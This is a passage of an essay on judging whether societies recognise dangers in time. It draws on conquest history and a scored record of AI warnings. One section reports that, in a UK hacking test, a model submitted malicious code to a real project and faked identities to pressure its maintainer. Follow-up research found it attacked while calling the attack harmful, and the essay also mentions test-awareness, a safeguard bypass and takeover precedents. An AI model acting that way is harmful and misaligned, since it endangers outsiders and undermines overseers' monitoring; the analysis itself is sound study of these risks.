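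One remedy is to count the ruin that a response might itself cause. Suppose that a war has a chance *r* of bringing about a loss as large as the one it should prevent, perhaps by setting off a revolt. Its expected cost is then *C* + *rL*, and its threshold becomes

*C*/(*eL*) + *r*/*e*.

The threshold cannot fall below *r*/*e*, however large the loss. In the invented example, a 5 percent chance that war would ruin the king raises the threshold for war by ten percentage points, from 20 to 30 percent. Even the historian who sees a 29 percent danger in hindsight could then no longer condemn him for not fighting. If Moctezuma did fear that a battle near his capital would set off a rebellion, he was weighing a risk of this kind, which a warning about only the size of the danger would omit.

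### The duty to inquire

If judges consider only what people knew, a ruler can escape blame by never asking questions. Philosophers discuss this problem as culpable ignorance, which is ignorance a person is to blame for.

In 1877 W. K. Clifford described a shipowner who has doubts about his old ship. Instead of paying for an inspection, he talks himself into believing it is safe, and it sinks carrying emigrants. Clifford held that the owner's sincerity did not excuse him, because he had no right to his belief on the evidence he had. Clifford's judgment was free of outcome bias, since he added that the owner would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely.

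In "Culpable Ignorance" (1983), Holly Smith divided cases of blameworthy ignorance into two acts. In her example, a doctor damages a premature baby's eyes by giving it too much oxygen. He does not know the risk because he has not read the latest issue of his medical journal. Smith called the earlier failure to read the journal the benighting act and asked whether blame for it extends to the later harm. Her division helps historians make the accusation specific, because anyone who says a ruler should have known has to name the benighting act, such as a report he refused to hear, and date it.

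Gideon Rosen argued in 2003 that such accusations are very hard to prove. On his view, ignorance is culpable only if it results from an earlier culpable failure. If the person did not realize that this earlier failure was wrong, its culpability depends on a still earlier one. The chain stops only where someone knew what he ought to do and did not do it, and outsiders can seldom be confident that this happened. William FitzPatrick replied in 2008 that blame does not require a knowing failure. People can be to blame if they had a fair opportunity to learn the truth and missed it through arrogance, laziness or some other fault that others could reasonably expect them to control.

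Rosen's doubts apply especially to a ruler who died five centuries ago and left no diary. FitzPatrick's test is easier to use because opportunities leave more traces than states of mind. It suggests a limited duty to inquire, which holds when people have some reason to ask, have the means to find out, and could get an answer before the latest useful date. A Delaware judge set a similar rule for company directors in the 1996 *Caremark* case, holding that they must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings problems to their attention.

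The invented example shows how much an inquiry can be worth. With a 17 percent chance of danger, the king's best choice is preparation, which has an expected net benefit of about 0.7 units. Suppose he first sends a spy, whose findings are independent of the strangers' question but just as informative. Bad news raises the probability of danger to 46 percent, which makes war worthwhile. Good news lowers it to 5 percent, and the king need not act. Averaged over both results, the expected net benefit is about 3.9 units. The king should therefore spend up to about three units on the spy, three times what he would spend on preparation. The spy's findings have no value if he returns after the latest useful date.

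Hindsight can affect this duty too, because the right question looks obvious to anyone who knows the answer. After the arrest in 1994 of Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who had spied for Moscow, the agency asked a team of specialists how it could have caught him earlier. As Lebow describes it, they imagined various procedures and asked which would have exposed him. That is a sensible way to find missed opportunities, but it also requires asking whom else each procedure would have implicated. One that would have caught Ames might also have cast suspicion on hundreds of innocent colleagues, and the agency would have had to investigate them all.

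Moctezuma seems to have done most of what this duty required. He had lookouts, painters and a constant stream of messengers, though he could not send anyone to Spain. Jerónimo de Aguilar, who later interpreted between Maya and Spanish for Cortés, would have been a better source. He had lived in Yucatán since a shipwreck in 1511 and could have described the Spanish colonies in the Caribbean. But Yucatán lay outside the empire, and there is no good evidence that the court knew he existed. Historians know where Aguilar was because Cortés found him, so they cannot fairly blame Moctezuma for not finding him.

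Atahuallpa has less of an excuse. Armed strangers marched towards him for weeks, and he could have chosen a second observer from tens of thousands of men. Sending one would have taken almost no effort, and the observer could have reported back before Atahuallpa entered the square. We can make this criticism without guessing how dangerous he thought the strangers were or claiming that the ambush was obvious. But it relies on accounts by Pizarro's companions, and it would be wrong if Atahuallpa sent other observers whom they never noticed.

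## Warnings about AI so far: what was predicted and what happened

Historians have to judge Atahuallpa from the accounts of the men who captured him. Warnings about advanced AI are easier to judge fairly, because most of them have a date and an author, and nobody yet knows how the technology will turn out. A fair record gives each warning's author, exact claim, deadline and result. It also includes reassurances, since wrongly calling a danger remote is as much an error as raising a false alarm.

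### Early alarms and reassurances

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that wrote fairly fluent text, but withheld the full version because it feared people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation. It released larger versions in stages and the full one in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse. The warning about GPT-2 itself was a false alarm, although people later used better models to produce spam and fake text in bulk. The nine-month delay did little harm, so even a small chance of misuse could have justified it.

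Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, gave a warning in 2016 that was easier to check. He said that medical schools should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years, though he added that it might take ten. Five years later, hospitals still depended on radiologists. In January 2024, the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years, and pointed to AI-made fakes and the coming elections. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 known uses of AI in that year's elections. They found that half were not deceptive, and that people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI.

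Other warnings have come true. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues warned that a system told only to complete a task might damage things its designers had not thought to mention.

Some reassuring predictions were also wrong. In January 2022 the AI researcher Yann LeCun said that a model trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. By 2023 language models routinely answered questions like this correctly. Andrew Ng said in 2015 that he worried about evil AI no more than about overpopulation on Mars. His remark is harder to judge because he didn't say when the worry might become reasonable.

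The best-known warning also contained no prediction that anyone could check. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives, including Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The sentence gave no probability, date or mechanism. It is strong evidence of which prominent people thought the danger was serious in 2023.

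### What forecasters expected in 2022

A 2022 forecasting tournament provides a better test because its organizers wrote the questions before anyone knew the answers, so nobody could later keep only the forecasts that came true. Of the 169 participants, some were experts in a relevant field and others were superforecasters, who have unusually good records at predicting events. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions now have answers. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to four levels of AI performance that models have since reached.

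| Milestone | Experts in the field | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. For each of the four results, dividing the experts' probability by the superforecasters' gives a likelihood ratio between 2.2 and 3.7 in favour of the experts' view of AI. If the results were independent, the ratios would multiply to about 65. But the same general improvement in models produced all four, so together they count for little more than one result.

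The forecasters overestimated progress in carbon capture, so they were not simply cautious about technology. Superforecasters expected machines to be capturing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million. People sometimes overestimate AI too. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores a survey about 2025 in which forecasters predicted higher results than AI achieved on some benchmarks.

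The tournament's scores do not show who is right about the larger danger. Over all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and individual members of both groups did no better than a formula that extended the current trend. Participants' accuracy was almost uncorrelated with how much existential risk they expected.

The institute now runs a standing panel of 339 experts who answer regular surveys (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). In August and September 2025, the panel considered whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous questions in mathematics (*Wave 2*, 2025). The experts put the chance at 20 percent by 2030 and 60 percent by 2040, Aigazine reported. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with AI met that description in November 2026, about fourteen months after the survey.

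### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic, an AI company, announced Claude Mythos Preview and restricted the model to selected organizations because of its hacking ability. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* reports that the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for its partners to use the model to secure their own software.

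People who remembered GPT-2 had reason to doubt Anthropic's warning about Mythos. As with OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019, a company was calling its own product dangerous while outsiders could not examine it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was OpenAI's research director that year. Gary Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quoted an early reaction that the announcement "smells overhyped". In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, the podcaster Rob Wiblin responded to critics who had called him alarmist and put the chance that they were right at 50 percent.

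Unlike the GPT-2 warning, this one contained claims that outsiders could soon test. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that the model improved on earlier ones, especially in simulated multi-stage attacks. But the institute could not tell whether the model could attack well-defended systems, as Quinn reported for the trade press.

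The fullest review, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), separates exploiting a known flaw from finding a new one. For exploitation, it combines about 15 benchmarks into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90 percent range of 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had judged the two models equal because they looked at an early version of Mythos or at tests on which both models scored near the maximum.

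The evidence on finding flaws is much less clear. Across 21 notable organizations, recorded serious flaws were 142 percent above the 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But spending on finding them had also risen sharply, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same money. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of software, used Mythos Preview, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than earlier tools. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's main advantage may be that it raises fewer false alarms, because a model that can build a working exploit can check that a flaw is real.

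Anthropic was therefore right about exploitation, but its claim about discovery remains unproven. No one knows whether an open release in April would have caused serious harm, because Anthropic did not release the model openly. Sceptics noted that the launch of GPT-5.5 had caused no catastrophe, but GPT-5.5 was worse at building exploits, so its launch is weak evidence that an open release of Anthropic's model would have been safe.

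### A model that attacked real people during a test

In July 2026 UK AISI gave seven models a hacking exercise on a simulated network, in 122 runs. According to its *Incident Report*, models in ten of those runs took 19 actions against real people and organizations outside the exercise. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm.

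The conduct appeared in nine of 43 runs with Mythos 5, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms. It also appeared in one of 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and in none of the other 44. These counts are limited evidence of danger outside the test. Even for Mythos 5, 21 percent is not a reliable rate, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used.

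The conditions also made such conduct more likely. The institute had switched off the developers' filters and allowed internet access. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task look impossible by the intended route, and nobody had told the models not to deceive outsiders. These conditions make the incident weaker evidence about ordinary use, but they don't fully explain it, because the model also behaved this way in some runs where it had the instructions it needed.

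The main uncertainty is whether Mythos 5 would attack only people it had good reason to consider fictional, since it often described the maintainer in its reasoning as part of the simulation. If so, the incident would be weak evidence of wider danger. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by restarting the task from the model's summary of its work and adding evidence that the maintainer was a real outsider. All consequences in the reruns were simulated.

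With about four such additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was not allowed. But even with 16 additions, it attacked in every sample. When the researchers also inserted a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 samples. Six of the seven models they tested often attacked in situations where, when asked, they called the attack harmful.

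Much of the model's reasoning was also poor. It often treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI. Human programmers who use such assistants keep the same file, so it is almost no evidence either way. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect motivated reasoning, in which a model reaches whatever conclusion lets it continue. They warn that this could also mislead monitoring systems that check a model's reasoning for signs of misconduct.

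These experiments make the incident much more informative, though a model may still have detected that the reruns were artificial. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of this part of the study for that reason. They advise evaluators to treat bad conduct as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. The incident is strong evidence that a leading model's answers about right conduct can be a poor guide to what it does on a long, hard task. It is much weaker evidence about how often this happens in ordinary use, and weaker still about the risk of a catastrophe.

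Newer Claude models attacked less often. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this is due to better training or to the models' awareness of being tested. If a model recognizes tests, it is about as likely to behave well in them whether or not it would do so elsewhere, so its good conduct in tests is very weak evidence of safety.

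### The record so far

The table shows the status of each entry on December 5, 2026. "Failed reassurance" covers forecasts that gave a low probability to something that then happened, although a single event cannot prove that the probability was wrong.

| Date | Author | Claim | Deadline | Result | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Ng | Worrying about evil AI is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars | None | None to check | Cannot be scored |
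| 2016 | Amodei, Olah and colleagues | AI pursuing a task may harm things its designers did not mention | None | Models targeted outsiders in the UK test | Borne out |
| 2016 | Hinton | Deep learning will outperform radiologists | 2021 | Hospitals still depended on radiologists | False alarm |
| 2019 | OpenAI | People could misuse the full GPT-2 on a large scale | None | Little misuse of GPT-2, much of later models | Mixed |
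| January 2022 | LeCun | Models trained on text will never learn what happens to objects on a pushed table | Never | Models answered correctly by 2023 | Failed reassurance |
| 2022 | Superforecasters | 2.3% chance of a gold-level Olympiad result by 2025 | 2025 | AI reached that level in July 2025 | Failed reassurance |
| 2022 | Superforecasters | 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm that human-level general AI exists | 2030 | Not yet due | Open |
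| May 2023 | Signatories of the extinction statement | The risk of extinction deserves global priority | None | None to check | Cannot be scored |
| January 2024 | World Economic Forum | Misinformation is the most severe risk of the next two years | January 2026 | AI-made fakes had little visible effect on the 2024 elections | False alarm about elections |
| 2025 | Expert panel | 20% chance by 2030, and 60% by 2040, that AI helps solve a Millennium Prize Problem | 2030 and 2040 | Riemann hypothesis proved with AI in November 2026 | Mixed |
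| April 2026 | Anthropic | Mythos Preview is a leap in finding and exploiting software flaws | Immediate | Clear leap in exploiting, unclear in finding | Mixed |
| Before July 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | Internet access during hacking tests is an acceptable risk | Each test | Models targeted real people | Failed reassurance |
| June 2026 | Expert panel | 62% chance of a major harm event caused by AI | 2050 | Not yet due | Open |
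| June 2026 | Expert panel | 50% chance that the US, UK or EU restricts a model's first release on safety grounds | 2030 | Not yet due | Open |

Most of these entries were chosen because they are famous, so their proportions are not a base rate for AI warnings. UK AISI's own failed reassurance is the least famous entry and perhaps the most useful. Its staff had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier models, and the institute admits they did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. Organizations seldom publish such assumptions until something goes wrong, so any list of public statements will undercount them.

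A warning with no deadline cannot be scored fairly, because it can come true but can never be proved wrong. This is a reason to discount even the "borne out" entry for 2016. LeCun's "never" had the opposite weakness, since one counterexample could refute it but no amount of waiting could confirm it. The extinction statement is also hard to score because nobody would be left to record the outcome if extinction happened.

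A forecast with an exact definition still can't be checked if nobody can observe the event. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) forecasts the arrival of an AI that the leading company would keep over its human software engineers if it had to choose between them for coding, but a company may never face that choice. An observable event can also narrowly miss a forecast's definition. On June 12, two days after the panel's survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. This did not resolve the panel's last forecast because the models had already been released.

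### Who has noticed, who agrees and who has acted

Experts, the public and governments have all noticed advanced AI but have made less progress in identifying the danger. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, forecasters were asked about an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. They most often named AI errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks, followed by military systems. Many signers of the 2023 statement instead feared the loss of human control.

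In that survey, from May and June 2026, the median superforecaster gave such an event a 70 percent chance of happening by 2050, compared with 62 percent for the median expert and 35 percent among the public. The experts also gave a one in four chance that it would happen by 2031 if it happened at all, which implies an overall chance of roughly 16 percent by that year.

There is less agreement about anything larger. The median expert put the chance of AI causing a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2 percent if AI progresses slowly and 10 percent if it progresses fast. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* objects that the "slow" case may be too fast, because it assumes contested advances such as capable household robots by 2030. If so, the survey did not cover a future in which AI stalls.

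The same experts expect large benefits. In the panel's next survey, they associated rapid progress with a ten-year rise in life expectancy, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. Anyone who later asks why these people did not stop will have to consider that stopping meant giving up that expected gain. Historians will also be able to date when the experts changed their minds, because the panel has begun to repeat old questions, as the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* notes.

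Governments have moved towards a response, but not steadily. In 2023 OpenAI called for licences for powerful models, and world leaders held a summit on AI safety. The US government later began to oppose state regulation, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Mythos helped to reverse that. LawAI reports that Representative Lori Trahan wrote that its hacking ability had moved her to support a federal safety bill. In July 2026 she and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, as the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte announced in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). In September Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim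 and Irwin, 2026) reports that by October the White House had a Super Intelligence Force and the Republican chairman of a key House committee supported a "kill switch".

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare the three main bills as they stood on December 4. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models:

- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, and Obernolte has not formally joined it;
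- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model;
- the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow.

None of these proposals is law, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not start for 18 months. Hashim and colleagues also mention a poll in which voters wanted the next president to support a slowdown. The public rates a major harm less likely than experts do, so people's readiness to act does not depend only on how likely they think the harm is.

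Some institutions have already acted without a new law. The UK institute is adding live monitoring and tighter network controls to its tests, and Anthropic delayed training its next model in November. The White House has told leading developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31. As of December 2026, many officials believe the danger is serious and some have acted, but Congress has not decided, so a careful historian could not simply say that the United States has or has not recognized the danger.

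### The sceptics' reading

Kapoor and Narayanan make the most developed case for reading this record calmly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because people and institutions adopt new tools slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. The record gives this argument real support. The four milestones that forecasters most clearly underestimated were all capabilities, not harms. The predictions about radiologists and election fakes failed largely because the people who made them were too quick to infer a system's effects on the world from its capabilities.

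The two researchers also argued in 2024 that estimates of existential risk are too unreliable to guide policy. There is no reference class of species that built advanced AI, no tested theory from which to derive a probability, and no quick way to learn whose intuitions are reliable. In the 2022 tournament, for example, AI experts put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, superforecasters put it at 0.38 percent, and months of debate did little to narrow the gap.

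Even the incidents of 2026 partly fit their view. Software companies used Mythos Preview to repair their products, and a human reviewer stopped the malicious code with an ordinary check. Afterwards, the UK institute mostly advised businesses to follow standard security practice.

The case is weaker for the most advanced systems. GPT-2's harmless release is little evidence about models that can carry out an attack over several days. Slow adoption also offers little protection inside an AI company, which can use its own model the day it finishes training. UK AISI warns that capable agents used in internal research may exceed their authority before any customer has adopted them. It adds that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on an alert human.

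Both sides can record parts of their view as forecasts, and Narayanan co-authored the paper on the expert panel. The panel expects AI to assist with 18 percent of American work hours by 2030, up from 4.1 percent when it was first asked, according to Aigazine. A result near 4 percent would strongly support the claim that institutions adopt AI slowly, and one far above 18 percent would be strong evidence against it.

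## A fair standard of timely recognition for advanced AI

Conquests entered the debate about AI as evidence about how much power a takeover requires. Some researchers thought an AI could take over the world only if it was stronger than the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, offers three Iberian conquerors as counterexamples. Cortés landed with about 500 men and Pizarro with 168. Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand in his campaign to seize the ports that controlled trade in the Indian Ocean, and in several battles his enemies had more cannons than he did. Kokotajlo credits all three with slightly better technology, and with better strategy and diplomacy learned from experience. Pizarro could copy Cortés, and the Portuguese had been taking African ports for a century. He concludes that a takeover by a small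 AI is less implausible than people sometimes think.

He acknowledged that he was not a historian and had not studied the cases in detail. He thought they could suggest something about AI but not prove it.

Matthew Barnett and other readers replied that Kokotajlo had underrated disease. He added a caveat that his lesson held "in times of chaos & disruption, at least", then withdrew it after reading three history books. He notes that plague played no part in Afonso's success. But Afonso only took ports, while epidemics struck both of the empires that fell, so the lesson fits his cases better with the caveat than without it. Bengal is a better example for Kokotajlo. Robert Clive of the East India Company won the battle of Plassey there in 1757 without help from an epidemic, after the ruler's commander agreed to change sides. But the Mughal empire had already fragmented, which is also a kind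 of disruption.

The conquistadors' local allies make it doubtful that the force was small. By Kokotajlo's own figures, about 1,000 Spaniards fought at Tenochtitlan in 1521 beside 80,000 to 200,000 allied warriors. He attributes the conquistadors' success in dividing local peoples partly to cunning but mostly to other factors, which he hardly describes. The Tlaxcalans, for example, had their own reasons to fight the Mexica. A historian could equally say that a Mexican coalition destroyed the city and that the Spaniards later took it over. Kokotajlo also writes that the conquests succeeded more or less without support from home, but newly arrived ships brought Cortés men and powder when his alliance was failing.

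Kokotajlo denies that he picked convenient cases. He says the conquistadors had few failures, and that he predicted a third success before he found Afonso. Making the prediction first was a good idea, but he looked only for a success. With so many expeditions to choose from, he would probably have found one even if most had failed. Some expeditions did fail. Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and four of them reached Mexico City eight years later. Afonso himself failed to take Aden in 1513, which left the Red Sea open to his rivals.

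These corrections leave a claim about what is possible, with no estimate of how often it happens. A newcomer can win control of a divided society without being stronger than everyone in it, if enough factions prefer it as a partner. Kokotajlo's AI scenario depends on the same point. He imagines people with AI advisers defeating people without them, until the advisers have become the real rulers. This danger would look like help to the winning side, as the Spaniards did to the Tlaxcalans.

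### How AI differs from a fleet

The Mexica could not stop Spanish ships from leaving Cuba. Societies build AI themselves, so they can respond before an advanced system exists, and they have less excuse if they do nothing. But rival companies and governments each decide whether to build it, and each can say, perhaps truthfully, that the others would have gone ahead anyway.

AI developers also discuss the dangers in advance. In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace the frontier". *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) takes this to mean controlling when AIs above a given level of capability appear. People who later judge the companies' leaders can therefore fairly assume that the leaders had heard the case for slowing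 down, but not that they should have found it convincing, because the signers read the same arguments and worked at the same few companies, so their judgments were not independent.

Atahuallpa relied on one envoy's two-day visit, whereas a developer can test a model thousands of times. But the test results are hard to interpret. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models distinguish tests from real use more often than they did a year earlier, and that they exploit loopholes in the tests. It also describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be. A fair judge should blame a developer who ran no tests, but should not treat good results as proof that a developer had nothing to worry about.

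Developers can also keep much better records than any court could in 1519. They can even store the model itself, so a later inquiry could question it again under the original conditions, which no historian can do with Cortés. However, the developers own these records and may have reasons not to keep them.

There may be much less time to respond to advanced AI than there was in Mexico, where at least a year passed between the first foreign ships and the Spaniards' entry into Tenochtitlan. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer of that year. If AI systems take over the work of improving AI, it could be too late for a slow response, such as a new law, before anyone has clear evidence of danger.

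### The dispute over waiting for evidence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that there will be no unmistakable signal that AGI is near. AGI is AI that can do roughly the whole range of human intellectual work. Smoke under a door, he pointed out, is a better sign of fire than a ringing alarm. People still leave the building when the alarm rings, because each of them knows that the others have heard it too, so nobody looks foolish for going. He drew on a 1960s experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Of the students who were alone, 75 percent reported the smoke, compared with only 10 percent of those sitting with two people who had secretly agreed to ignore it.

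The experiment concerns the third stage of recognition, believing that the danger is serious. All the students could see the smoke, but most of those who were with other people waited for someone else to treat it as a problem.

The record of AI milestones supports Yudkowsky. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* lists feats that people proposed as signs of imminent AGI, including winning at chess and Go, creating art and driving cars. AI achieved them without general agreement that AGI was near. The page suggests that a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad could serve as an alarm if people agreed on its meaning beforehand, but AI reached gold-medal level in 2025 without such an agreement.

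Yudkowsky's historical argument is weaker. He wrote that major technologies often still seem decades away five years before they arrive. A reader on the forum MetaFilter objected that people had been predicting AI within ten years for longer than the reader had been alive. Both may be right, since Yudkowsky was counting misses while the reader was counting false alarms.

Events in 2026 also suggest that people can respond without a single agreed alarm. Mythos Preview's hacking ability helped persuade a member of Congress to support a safety bill. The employees' open letter worked partly as an alarm, because each signer could see that many colleagues were worried too.

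Bengio and colleagues call the problem of deciding when to act the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, but evidence about their effects takes time to gather. Policymakers may entrench measures that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed if they wait for conclusive evidence. Their own report is an example of how quickly such evidence can become outdated. In February 2026 they judged that AI systems did not yet have the capabilities to escape human control with no clear way for people to regain it. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that by September OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models because an internal model had bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorized internet access. That incident fell far short of a permanent loss of control, but policymakers relying on the February report did not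 have this evidence.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that concrete evidence may come too late. But they object to basing policy on the available probabilities, because governments must set priorities and cannot prepare for every speculative threat, such as an alien invasion. Expert estimates do vary widely. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts Roman Yampolskiy's estimate of a 99 percent chance of catastrophe with Yann LeCun's of effectively zero. The survey also found that the experts who knew least about AI safety were the least worried. This may mean that learning about the risks makes people worry, or that people who worry are more likely to study them.

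*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) answers that rough probabilities are unavoidable when doing nothing is one of the options. It draws a comparison with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against launching in the cold. Like people who warn about AI, the engineers had no large statistical trials and had to rely on judgment. The comparison slightly favors those who warn about AI, because the engineers could point to damaged seals from earlier flights.

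Each argument holds for a different kind of response. A decision to halt all AI research may depend on whether the probability of catastrophe is 1 percent or 20 percent, and nobody can settle that. Precautions that take few resources are like the king's lookouts in the earlier example. To justify refusing them, officials need to be almost certain that AI is safe, and unreliable probability estimates cannot support that confidence.

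### A standard in seven steps

A fair standard therefore cannot require everyone to agree on the probability of disaster. It can require governments and developers to do the following before they know the outcome:

1. Name the danger and the deadline for acting.
2. Grade the possible responses by cost.
3. Publish the alarm threshold for each response.
4. Commit in advance to triggers, the observations that will set off each response.
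5. Accept a stated rate of false alarms.
6. Fund the search for evidence.
7. Preserve dated dissent for later judges.

The danger has to be specific enough for an outsider to recognize. "AI gets out of hand" is too vague. An AI that builds its own successor without human help is a better candidate, though people would still have to agree on how much help counts. The deadline for acting is the date the danger might arrive, minus the time a response needs to take effect. If such a system might exist in 24 months and a law would take 18 months to start working, Congress has six months to pass it. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, compares late action to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than the driver thinks. Naming a danger and a deadline fails if the harm comes in a form that nobody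 named, or if the date passes without harm and people conclude that the danger was imaginary, when only the date was wrong.

Ranking the responses by how demanding they are helps separate what people agree on from what they don't. The least demanding are better records and embedded evaluators, who are outside inspectors with roughly the same access as employees. Waiting periods, during which a company may not use a new model to develop the next one, are more demanding, and a complete halt is the most demanding. Anthropic's chief executive and his critics at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Kokotajlo founded, disagree sharply about a halt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls it infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and the world would lose great benefits. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier,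 Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) favors pausing AI research as soon as possible and trying to negotiate an international slowdown, because he thinks it would take many years to make the risk very small. Both support embedded evaluators, mandatory testing and risk assessments.

The grading will be biased if the graders bear the costs of delay but only a small part of the possible loss. A company loses sales every week it waits, while the harm from a catastrophe would fall mostly on people outside it. Governments can make the opposite mistake by ignoring benefits that would have gone to people who don't yet know they need them, such as future patients.

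A response is worthwhile when the probability of harm exceeds *C*/(*eL*), where *C* is the cost of the response, *L* is the loss and *e* is the chance that the response works. Publishing a threshold therefore means publishing estimates of all three. These estimates can look more precise than they are, and a company can choose them to justify what it already wanted to do. But even bad estimates help a later judge, who can see whether a company raised its threshold as the danger came closer.

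Triggers are meant to prevent that. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed one based on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Better models usually have lower perplexity, so developers would agree not to go below a set limit until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Pachocki admits that the measure is hard to compare between companies and misses advances made after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that companies could game it. For instance, a very capable model that never used the letter Z would predict ordinary text badly and could stay above the limit.

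Another kind of trigger is the safety case, where development stops unless the developer persuades outside auditors that a model will not cause harm or escape control. Westover objects that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgment under heavy commercial pressure, and he expects them to approve dangerous models. He also notes that blocking models that misbehave discourages companies from running tests that might reveal misbehavior.

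A trigger works only if somebody enforces it. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, welcomes Amodei's warnings but argues that the AI industry cannot restrain itself. Amodei had compared outside monitoring of Anthropic to bank regulation, but as Karpf points out, bank regulators are effective because the government can impose serious penalties. Karpf also notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market launch. That is reasonable evidence of what the company would be willing to sacrifice, though Amodei could answer that a public company is no more dangerous than a private one.

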